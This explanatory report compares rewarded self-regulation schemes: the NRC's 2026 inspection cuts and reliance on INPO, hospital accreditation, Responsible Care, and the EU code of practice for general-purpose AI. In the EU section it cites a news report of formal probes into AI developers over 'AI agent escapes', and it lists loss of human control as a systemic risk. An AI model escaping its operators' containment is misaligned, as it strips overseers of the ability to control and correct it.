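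It may be better to think of the cut as a reward the industry earned together. If INPO's pressure on weak plants helped produce the good record, its members' dues paid for some of the benefit. The industry also has a shared reason to maintain the record, because the commissioners have told the staff that they may increase inspections again if safety performance declines significantly. But no single utility gains much from this by staying in INPO, because one that left would still get the lighter inspections as long as the others kept up the record.

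### Nieh, Crowell and the fear of self-policing

Camacho reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified the inspection cut by pointing to the strength of the industry's safety culture. Nieh told Camacho in April 2026 that today's levels of safety and reliability are possible because of INPO, and that its process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". According to Nuclear Engineering International, Nieh was an executive at the utility Southern Nuclear and had been on loan to INPO for more than a year when the Senate confirmed him to the NRC. He had promised to remain fully committed to the agency's independence.

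Crowell also finds INPO's assessments useful, but he wrote in his vote that the NRC should treat them as complementary to its own oversight and "not as a replacement". The two commissioners could agree on every fact about INPO and still disagree about what the NRC can safely stop doing because of it. INPO may examine a plant more closely than the NRC does, but it can't fine the plant or order it to shut down. It reports to the utility's chief executive and keeps its findings from the public, so people can't use its work, however good, to tell whether a plant is obeying the law.

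Crowell objected most strongly to two changes that work together. One affects which problems NRC inspectors put in their public reports. Inspectors could previously include a fault that might cause trouble later, but the new criteria normally require some actual effect. A mistake that causes an emergency shutdown counts, but a weakness that could only make one more likely is "minor". The plant must still correct it, but the only record will often be in the plant's corrective action programme, its own system for logging and fixing problems.

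The staff also proposed to end the team inspections that examine those programmes every two years. Over ten years, inspections under that procedure had produced 972 findings, but only 12 were above the lowest grade, and the teams had made none of those 12. The staff argued that resident inspectors could take over the work. Crowell replied that this missed the purpose of the teams, which was to check that a plant could find and fix its own problems before they became serious.

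He cited a dissenting view among the staff that raising the threshold for reporting while abolishing the team inspections could let problems grow before anyone at the NRC noticed them. King's paper records a formal non-concurrence about the reporting criteria, but the NRC has kept the non-concurrence private. The sign-off sheet lists the head of Region III, the agency's Midwestern office, as not concurring.

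The other commissioners who published votes shared some of this concern. In *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Wright wanted to keep the teams because they bring a fresh perspective to a plant. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) wrote that the changes as a whole mean "greater reliance on licensees to identify and correct deficiencies", and therefore wanted the NRC to reconsider its agreement with INPO.

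The commissioners approved most of the plan on 25 March 2026. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memo recording their decision, keeps the team inspections of corrective action programmes but schedules them every three years, with smaller teams and a narrower scope. The staff had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners, at Nieh's urging, made it every three years. Crowell and Marzano had opposed any move away from annual inspections until the NRC had reviewed the new arrangement.

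The headline figure barely reflects these late changes. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, puts the restored team inspections at 35 hours a year. Making the engineering inspection less frequent saves about 117 hours a year. If everything else in the staff's plan stayed the same, a typical site would get about 1,163 hours a year, a cut of roughly 42% rather than 38%.

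Outside critics object to the whole direction of policy. Before the vote, Nilsen (2026) wrote in the CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency* that the cuts would allow more self-policing. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Fukushima, where the Japanese utility's "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems after years of collusion with the government. An NRC staff member told Nilsen that its inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed.

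The NRC has replied that it isn't giving up its independent role. Resident inspectors will still be at every site, utilities must still correct every violation, and inspectors will have more freedom to concentrate on the greatest risks. NRC chairman Nieh said the changes "right-size" the programme and the agency would keep adjusting it as performance changes.

Macfarlane's example applies more directly to the cut than to INPO. INPO's team members come from outside the plant, and their employers would all suffer from an accident there, so they have reasons to be strict that a utility inspecting itself may lack. But when the commissioners cut inspection hours, they left more to the utilities themselves, especially through the corrective action programmes, and did not ask INPO to do more. The NRC also plans to stop running its own mock attacks on plants after the current three-year cycle and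 to observe drills that the utilities conduct instead. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticised this as weakening a programme that Congress had required after the September 2001 attacks.

Training accreditation is a better model of deference because the NRC can name what it relies on. The 2026 inspection cut has no such substitute. The NRC will review its agreement with INPO, as Marzano asked, but only after it assesses the new inspection programme, which it aims to do by December 2028. If the NRC is relying on INPO to catch what its own inspectors no longer look for, by then it will have done so for more than two years without stating this in any agreement.

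Later changes may also get less public attention. According to Morgan Lewis, the commissioners have decided that the staff will normally handle future revisions to the inspection programme, and can report them in notes that the NRC doesn't always publish.

Crowell ended his vote with a warning from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, whose investigators concluded that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running. The commissioners' decision refers to a shift of the agency's resources "from oversight to licensing".

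### Why most start-ups have not joined

The Energy Department runs a pilot programme in which private companies test new reactors with the department's authorisation instead of an NRC licence. Camacho found that in April 2026 only one of its nine companies, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo said it hoped to join, possibly that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but did not commit, and the other four did not reply or did not say.

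Companies outside the pilot were more interested. The supplier programme had 11 members, including established firms such as Westinghouse and newer ones such as TerraPower and X-energy. INPO had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies, and Jeff Place, the INPO executive, said it was talking to most of the leading firms.

Aalo gave the fullest explanation for holding back. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to the company, said that INPO's approach needs careful thought before being applied to smaller reactors, and that it was too early to commit to INPO without knowing how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that the new reactor companies are trying to make money and question anything that does not directly help them do so. Newcomers have not seen how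 INPO's work can make a plant more reliable, and may see it as more red tape.

Place conceded that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors, but said that it had helped bring a next-generation reactor into operation in China. INPO has set up a committee through which new companies can influence how it works with them. Many of these companies plan to run their own plants and so will need to train operators, and Place expects them to turn to INPO for help. His main argument was that an accident at any one company would endanger the whole industry.

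A single start-up can leave others to pay for INPO. Aalo plans to use INPO's practices without committing to membership, which shows how much a firm can get without joining. To have a reason to join, a start-up needs benefits that only members receive, and for now there are few.

The NRC's acceptance of accredited training does not help a company while the Energy Department is authorising its reactor. A company seeking an NRC licence cannot benefit from it either until INPO accredits training for advanced reactors. The 2026 inspection cut does not apply to new designs. Insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price, but this matters less to a company that has only a design.

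The costs may also be proportionally higher for small companies, since INPO's dues rise with the number of sites and reactors. Aalo is developing a 10-megawatt reactor, according to East Idaho News' *INL, Idaho leaders and U.S. Energy Secretary launch 'golden age'* (2026), about a hundredth of the output of a typical large one. Unless INPO adjusts its dues for size, a company with many small reactors could pay far more per unit of electricity than a utility does.

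So staying out looks sensible for now, whatever the companies' attitude to safety. Morris's explanation may also be right, but the same firms could join if a regulator or a customer rewarded membership.

The pilot companies did not need INPO to reach their first goal. An executive order had called for three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Antares reached it on 4 June and Valar Atomics on 18 June. Aalo followed on 4 July, according to *Industry Accomplishment* from NRIC, a federal centre that supports reactor testing. None of the three had been in INPO's supplier programme in April. Five reactor designs had gone critical between June and early November, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026). These tests are little evidence of whether the companies could do without INPO later. Aalo's was at zero power, which is very different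 from running a plant safely for decades, the work INPO was set up to improve.

TerraPower, which is closer to that stage, has joined INPO. It announced its acceptance on 21 July 2026, and both organisations described it as the first advanced reactor company to become a member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and will need an operating licence from the NRC and have to satisfy the agency's training rule. It can expect to benefit from accreditation if INPO develops a programme for its kind of reactor. This fits the view that companies join when they are close to gaining the reward, although TerraPower was already in the supplier programme and may have joined mainly for INPO's advice.

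The value of INPO membership to start-ups now depends largely on how the NRC decides to inspect commercial microreactors, which Aalo said it was waiting to learn. The agency is still developing its oversight programme for advanced reactors, and King's paper leaves open whether their sites will need resident inspectors. Membership will save a company very little if the NRC inspects every small reactor lightly, but start-ups will have a much stronger reason to join if it inspects them closely and relies on INPO's findings for some of the work.

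## Whether rewarded members became safer in hospitals, chemicals and nuclear power

In three industries, researchers have tried to measure whether members of industry bodies become safer. American hospitals that qualify for government insurance payments by passing a private body's checks have about the same death rates as hospitals that state governments inspect. In the 1990s, members of the US chemical industry's voluntary programme cut their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical firms. American nuclear plants improved a great deal after INPO began work, but there are no non-members to compare them with.

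### How the choice to join distorts the figures

Firms choose whether to join, so members may already differ from outsiders when they join. Careful firms have a good reason to join because they already do most of what the body asks and can get the reward with little extra effort. Careless firms have a reason too, because a customer who sees the same badge on every member can't tell which ones deserve it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this problem, which economists call adverse selection, among the main challenges for industry bodies.

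The distortion can be large. Suppose an industry has ten careful firms with 2 accidents a year each and ten careless firms with 6, and it sets up a safety body that has no effect on accidents. If eight careful firms and two careless ones join, members average 2.8 accidents and outsiders 5.2, so the body appears to have greatly reduced accidents. If eight careless firms and two careful ones join, the averages are reversed and the body appears to cause accidents.

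### Deemed status in American hospitals

Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. Normally a state agency inspects a hospital to check this. Under the law, if a private body with an approved programme accredits the hospital instead, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, treats the hospital as meeting the conditions. CMS (2026), in a memo to state inspectors, calls this "deemed status" and stresses that accreditation is voluntary.

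In the 2021 fiscal year, 82% of the 4,272 hospitals in Medicare had chosen deemed status, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The Joint Commission, the largest and best-known accreditor, covered more than four-fifths of them. Hospitals hold a certificate from the Joint Commission for up to three years rather than joining it as members.

In return the hospital avoids routine state inspection. Accreditation is also faster for new facilities, because CMS tells state agencies to give low priority to those that could use an accreditor instead, behind nursing homes, complaints and several other kinds of work. CMS thinks this helps to explain why the number of deemed facilities of all kinds, including hospices and clinics, grew by 11% between 2019 and 2021.

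State inspectors can still visit a deemed hospital, either after a complaint or as a check on the accreditor. If they find that it fails a whole Medicare condition, CMS removes its deemed status and puts it under state supervision until it has fixed the problem. A hospital that takes too long can no longer participate in Medicare.

### Death rates at accredited hospitals

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies reviewed, using Medicare records of about 4.2 million admissions for 15 common illnesses and six kinds of surgery. The study counted deaths within 30 days of admission and unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge. It adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, location and teaching role.

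The differences were small. Among patients with the 15 illnesses, 10.2% died at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones. After surgery, 2.4% of patients died in both groups. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions after illness, 22.4% against 23.2%, but no clear advantage after surgery. Patients rated accredited hospitals a little lower, at 3.2 stars out of 5 against 3.4.

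Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Because they made four main comparisons, they set a stricter threshold for statistical significance than researchers usually do, and the difference in deaths from illness did not meet it. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences that fit the data, ran from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points in favour of accredited hospitals. If the true figure is 0.4, accredited hospitals have four fewer deaths per thousand patients, a difference most patients would care about.

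Even this small advantage is hard to interpret because hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation. Most of the state-inspected hospitals were rural, and about 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of those accredited by the Joint Commission. Lam and colleagues assumed that hospitals with more money would seek accreditation, which would make accreditation look better than it is. The bias could also run the other way, because a small rural hospital may send its sickest patients to a larger one, which is probably accredited, and billing records contain little information about how ill those patients were.

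State inspectors covered the hospitals without accreditation, so the study compares two kinds of inspection and cannot show whether inspection makes hospitals safer. Its results are fairly reassuring about whether the government can rely on private inspectors without harming patients.

Pellegrini (2019) defended accreditation against the study in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column in the American College of Surgeons' bulletin. Pellegrini argued that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve, and cited a count in which 135 of 170 articles favoured accreditation or certification and 4 were negative.

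That count gives weak and strong studies equal weight. Lam and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research on hospitals measured whether staff followed recommended procedures, many of which the Joint Commission itself emphasises and assesses. For example, *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Joint Commission staff, compared hospitals on 16 measures of care between 2004 and 2008 and found that accredited hospitals scored marginally better.

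There are fewer studies of patients' health, but they also tend to favour accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review from 2021, found 24 of them. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported none, and no study found overall harm. But several of the favourable results on deaths came from comparing hospitals that complied well with the accreditor's standards to hospitals that complied badly. A well-run hospital would probably have fewer deaths and better inspection results even if accreditation had no effect.

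The best evidence of a real effect comes from a study that compared accredited hospitals with themselves over time, not with other hospitals. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covered 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012, and looked at patients admitted from three weeks before each visit to three weeks after it. Patients admitted during the week of the inspection were less likely to die, and the death rate then returned to its usual level.

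The timing of the visits is unlikely to explain the result, since the hospitals did not know when the inspectors would come. Staff seem to have worked more carefully, or at least differently, while inspectors were present. The improvement faded within weeks, although a certificate can last three years.

Hospitals can also choose among accreditors, and deemed status is the same whichever they pick. The choice seems to make little difference to patients. Lam and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the Joint Commission over its competitors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, a 2026 comparison of the Joint Commission with its rival DNV, found a significant difference on only 1 of 24 measures, which is about what chance would produce with that many tests.

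### The faults accreditors missed

CMS used to check the accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of an accreditor's visit. The inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found. CMS then counted the hospitals where the inspectors found a "condition-level" fault, meaning the hospital failed a whole Medicare condition, and the accreditor had recorded nothing comparable. The table combines the report to Congress with earlier figures that CMS has published online.

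| Fiscal year | Hospitals checked | With serious faults | Of these, missed by the accreditor | Official disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 98 | 50 | 45 | 46% |
| 2017 | 95 | 47 | 43 | 45% |
| 2018 | 107 | 57 | 50 | 47% |
| 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% |
| 2020 (to 4 March) | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% |

Over the whole period, state inspectors found serious faults at 221 of 439 hospitals, and accreditors had missed them at 198 of the 221, or about 90%. The official miss rate is much lower because CMS divides by every hospital it checked, including those with no serious fault, which can make an accreditor's record look better than it is. For home health agencies in 2019, the official rate was 8%, although accreditors had missed serious faults at seven of the eight agencies that had them.

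The figures are still not a fair measure of how good the accreditors are. CMS assumes that a fault its inspectors find was already there up to 60 days earlier, which won't always be true. It counts faults that the state found and the accreditor missed, but not the reverse. Two competent teams might also disagree about a large hospital, and nobody can say how much disagreement is normal without sending two state teams to the same place. CMS warns that a high rate does not necessarily mean an accreditor is doing badly.

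Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*, an article on an earlier set of results, reports that most faults concerned the physical environment, along with fire safety, infection control and patients' rights. A blocked fire exit is a serious danger, but it won't affect 30-day death rates unless there is a fire. Accreditors could therefore miss many dangerous faults even if their hospitals had ordinary death rates.

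### What Medicare's agency has changed

The second visits stopped in March 2020, when CMS suspended all non-emergency inspections because of the pandemic. CMS (2024) proposed stricter rules for accreditors in February 2024 and issued the final version in June 2026, to take effect a year after publication.

CMS's memo on the rule describes some of the practices that prompted it. Some accreditors let hospitals choose periods when no inspection would take place, or told them when inspectors were coming. Some hospitals kept their accreditation after Medicare had expelled them. Accreditors also sold consulting services, including mock inspections, to the hospitals they evaluated.

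Under the new rule, accreditors must use Medicare's own conditions as their baseline, send their inspectors on the same CMS training course as state inspectors, arrive without notice, and withdraw accreditation from any hospital that Medicare expels. They may not run a mock inspection for a client before its first real one, or within 12 months of its re-accreditation (CMS press release, 2026). An accreditor with unacceptable scores will have to submit a public correction plan (CMS fact sheet, 2026).

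These changes address conflicts of interest, but the rule also ends the only regular measure of what accreditors miss. According to the American Hospital Association, the rule phases out the second visits and has state inspectors accompany the accreditor's team instead. CMS tried this on 30 visits in 2019 and resumed it in 2024. Joint visits spare hospitals an extra inspection and let CMS see how the accreditor works.

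However, accreditors will know which of their visits CMS is observing. Hospitals did better during Joint Commission visits, and the Joint Commission's inspectors may do better when a state official accompanies them. In 2024 CMS proposed to score accreditors on both the process and the outcome of their inspections, but only a "process disparity rate" appears in the 2026 memo. CMS may therefore learn more about how accreditors inspect hospitals than about how often they overlook something serious.

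### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Inspectors still visit unaccredited hospitals, but the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had no inspectors for about its first decade, even for members. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched it in 1989, when public opinion of chemical companies was falling. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984.

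Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes called for firms to reduce waste, for example, without specifying by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had not expelled anyone for falling short by the time two business school researchers studied the programme.

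*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care worked, using the EPA's public inventory of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which between 130 and 160 were in Responsible Care at any one time.

They first weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it is, based on the smallest spill a company must report. A pound of arsenic, which has a one-pound reporting threshold, counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, which has a 5,000-pound threshold. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. Finally, they averaged each firm's plant scores and tracked the changes from year to year.

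Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members, as were large firms, firms with well-known names and firms in dirtier branches of the industry. Customers who treated membership as a sign of a cleaner company would therefore have been misled.

King and Lenox suggest that poor performers had the most to gain from joining. They could learn from better-run companies. They could also use the programme as a "smoke screen", because firms that follow the same code look alike from outside, and a member could say after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. The data cannot separate these motives.

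Members then improved no faster than other firms, and in King and Lenox's simplest analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms, the effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This second test relied on limited data, because it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that the programme did harm, but they are more confident that it did not speed up its members' progress.

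The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and emissions fell faster after 1990, when Responsible Care began. Non-members accounted for the faster decline, while members continued to improve at about their previous rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefit, because the programme affected both.

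The study may also make members look dirtier than they were, if they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did. King and Lenox measured size by number of employees, so a firm that produced more per worker would look dirty for its size. They did not study industrial accidents or worker safety, which the codes also covered, and members may have done better there.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to Lenox that a modern management system had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. Responsible Care later added outside certification more generally. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

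The report gives credit for changes in the programme but does not measure emissions after them. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, when firms still assessed their own performance, so their result does not show whether Responsible Care works with outside checks.

### The MIT model of INPO

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with INPO, drawing on the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. INPO had far fewer companies to deal with, regulation protected them from much of the usual competition, and the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, after which the NRC made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

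Supporters of INPO also cite 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho describes as showing that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The research was a computer simulation, not a comparison of plants. *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, a master's thesis by Khan (1998), modelled how information moves between INPO and the utilities, then connected this to an existing model of a single utility.

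The results of a simulation like this follow from its assumptions. If the modeller assumes that plants learn from each other's breakdowns through INPO, and that this prevents some breakdowns, the simulated plants will shut down less often. The simulation can help explain how an industry body could improve both safety and profits, and why the benefit might take years to appear, but it can't establish that INPO improved the real plants, or by how much.

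US nuclear plants did improve. According to PNNL, a US national laboratory, the share of its maximum output that a typical unit could supply rose by nearly 20 percentage points between 1980 and 1997, to 81.6%, and unplanned automatic shutdowns fell. The NRC's later fleet statistics also show improvement. But INPO started work just after Three Mile Island, when utilities had many reasons to be more careful and the NRC was demanding more of them. With no plants outside INPO to compare, nobody can separate its effect from that of other changes.

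INPO's regular plant visits might provide a better test. A researcher could compare the months before and after each visit, as Barnett and colleagues compared weeks. If shutdowns and equipment failures fell after visits at many plants in many different years, a general trend would be an unlikely explanation. This comparison would measure only the effect of the visits and would miss any benefit that reaches all plants at once, such as a warning INPO sends to every member on the same day.

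### Testing the body's work and the reward separately

A lottery is the most reliable way to deal with firms' choice to join. A regulator willing to give lighter inspections to firms that pass a private body's checks could offer this to a random half of the firms that want it. Careful and careless firms would then be spread fairly evenly between the two halves. The regulator should compare all the firms that received the offer with all those that didn't, including any that later dropped out, because dropping out is also a choice.

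Where a lottery is impossible, researchers can use a change that firms did not choose, such as a reward that starts earlier in some states than in others. They can then compare how much firms improved in each place before and after the change. Following the same firms before and after they join is less reliable, because firms may join after a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. King and Lenox saw a similar pattern, in which firms with unusually high emissions tended to improve faster the following year.

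Even a lottery over the whole package would mix two effects. The body's own work, such as inspections and advice, may make firms safer. The reward may bring more firms under the body's checks, but it also removes some of the government's, and the firms might become less safe as a result. To separate these effects, a regulator would need three groups:

- firms that the private body checks and the government inspects less
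- firms that the private body checks and the government inspects as before
- firms that only the government inspects

The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the lighter inspections, and the difference between the second and third is the effect of the body's work.

CMS could come close to this with hospitals by choosing some accredited hospitals at random, continuing to send state inspectors to them as if they had no deemed status, and comparing their patients' outcomes with those at other accredited hospitals. The existing studies do not make this comparison. Barnett and colleagues measured the effect of private inspectors' visits while deemed status stayed the same. Lam and colleagues compared private inspection plus relief from state inspection with state inspection alone. King and Lenox studied a programme whose main benefit was reputation, with no promise of lighter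 inspection.

In nuclear power, INPO operated for some years before the NRC endorsed its training accreditation. But comparing safety in those years with later ones would mainly measure the effects of Three Mile Island.

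## What a company gains by signing the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gets a way to show that it obeys the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission has also promised to trust signatories more than other companies. But signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, and signatories can still face enforcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against two companies that have signed the whole code.

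In nuclear power, hospitals and chemicals, a private body ran the scheme. Under the code, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act against makers of general-purpose models, checks the signatories itself. A company that signs makes a public promise to its regulator, which undertakes to treat it better for doing so.

### The duties behind the code

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The AI Act regulates a model's "provider", the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required every provider to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

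Article 55 adds duties for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and keep the models secure.

The Act covers all this in a few paragraphs, and the code gives the details in three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form for recording the main facts about a model. *AI Act* (2025), a summary by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, lists the copyright chapter's commitments, which include respecting rights holders who have reserved their rights and setting up a complaints service. The safety and security chapter, which matters only to the most advanced developers, commits a company to writing and following a framework for finding and managing systemic risks.

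### Relying on a code and being presumed to comply

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists for the same duties. A provider that meets such a standard gets a presumption of conformity under Article 40. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Under Article 56, the AI Office helps companies and others draw up codes, and the Commission assesses them.

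The difference would matter most in a dispute. Suppose the AI Office suspects that a company has not properly assessed whether its model could help hackers. If the company had met a harmonised standard on risk assessment, the AI Office would have to presume that the company had complied unless it could prove otherwise. If the company had followed the code, it could offer this as evidence, and the AI Office would probably give it a lot of weight because the Commission has found the code adequate. But the law would not require the AI Office to presume that the company had complied. A company that had invented its own method would first have to persuade the AI Office that the method was good enough.

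The AI Act attaches a presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards, not to codes of practice. Lawyers sometimes miss this distinction. UGGC Avocats, for example, wrote that companies adhering to the code should benefit from a "presumption of compliance" with the duties it covers. In 2026 the EU's legislators explicitly ruled out a presumption for codes, writing in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, that codes "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity".

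They made this point to explain why they were removing the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act and give it "general validity" across the EU, which might have given the code more legal force. Under the rewritten Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. The Omnibus did not change Articles 53 and 55, so providers can rely on the code as they could before.

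The code is therefore an accepted means of compliance, like the nuclear industry's guidance on maintenance.

The code's legal role may also be temporary. A harmonised standard would supersede it, and companies could then get the presumption of conformity without signing anything. Such a standard could be years away, though. The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards for those systems were late.

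### What the Commission promises

The European Commission describes the rewards for signing mainly in guidance. In its questions and answers for prospective signatories, it promises to focus its enforcement on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the code, so a signatory knows roughly what the AI Office will ask about. It also promises signatories "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take. On its main page about the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission adds that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

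A company that signs still has to do the paperwork. If it has one of the most advanced models, it must send the AI Office its safety framework and a report on the model. If signing saves the company any work, it is because the company knows what to write in these documents.

The Commission also said that if a company did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would not necessarily consider the code broken. It would assume good faith and help the company catch up. The Commission gave the example of cybersecurity measures, which take time to put in place.

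Signing gave companies no extra protection from fines before 2 August 2026, because the Commission could not fine any provider until its enforcement powers began on that date. In that first year, signatories got closer help. The Commission said the AI Office would work closely with providers, "in particular those who adhere" to the code, according to EUbusiness, a news site on EU affairs.

Signing may also affect fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in a code when it sets the amount. This could be the most valuable reward for the largest companies. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, so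 even a small discount would be worth far more than any saving in paperwork.

But the Act does not require the Commission to lower the fine because of the commitments. The Commission might be lenient with a company that tried to keep its promises and fell short, or severe with one that used its signature to look careful. It has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so companies cannot know which to expect.

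### What a company must do if it does not sign

A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act and explain to the AI Office how it does so. The Commission expects it to report its measures and show that they are sufficient, for example with a "gap analysis" comparing them with those in the code. It may therefore have to study the code closely anyway and account for each difference.

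Companies that do not sign may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. The Commission presents this as a practical consequence of knowing less about how these companies work and needing more detail, including about changes to a model after its release.

Some practitioners already treat the code as the standard for all providers, including those that have not signed it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Legally, a non-signatory has to comply with the Act, and the code's chapters describe only one way to do that. But a company that must explain every departure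 from the code may find it easier to follow the code.

A company could also follow the whole code without signing it. Its gap analysis would show no gaps, and it could change its practices later without breaking a public promise. It might get most of the legal certainty that signatories get, but it could not count on the trust the Commission has promised them.

The threat of closer scrutiny depends on the AI Office's ability to carry it out. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU expand its staff for supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. A regulator with few staff benefits greatly when companies explain themselves in a standard form, but it may struggle to send extra questions to the others and study their answers. If companies outside the code expect no more attention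 than signatories get, they will have little reason to sign.

A company can sign only some chapters, but it loses the easier route to showing compliance for any chapter it omits. It can also withdraw its signature at any time. The Commission's questions and answers do not describe a way for the Commission to remove a signatory that breaks its commitments. Such a signatory would face enforcement of the Act itself, like any other provider.

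### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and European developers such as Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models have signed. (The separate 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content, which concerns far more organisations, had over 180 signatories on its first list.)

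To sign, a senior executive completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. Companies that may offer a general-purpose model in the future can also sign, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many regulated models the code covers.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. When it announced this in July 2025, it said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

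Meta refused to sign any part of the code on 18 July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The Commission, by contrast, claims that signing makes a company's legal position more certain. Kaplan and the Commission could both be right about different risks. A signatory has a clearer idea of how to satisfy the AI Office, but it has also made detailed public promises, and nobody yet knows how the Commission or a court would use them against it.

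Kaplan's second complaint has some merit on at least one point. Article 55 requires the most advanced developers to evaluate their models but does not mention outside evaluators. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to using independent evaluators, with some exceptions. A company that thinks it can satisfy Article 55 with its own tests has a reason not to promise more. However, the AI Office may expect outside testing from non-signatories too. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself.

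The best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are also missing from the list, apparently without having made a public refusal like Meta's.

### The Signatory Taskforce

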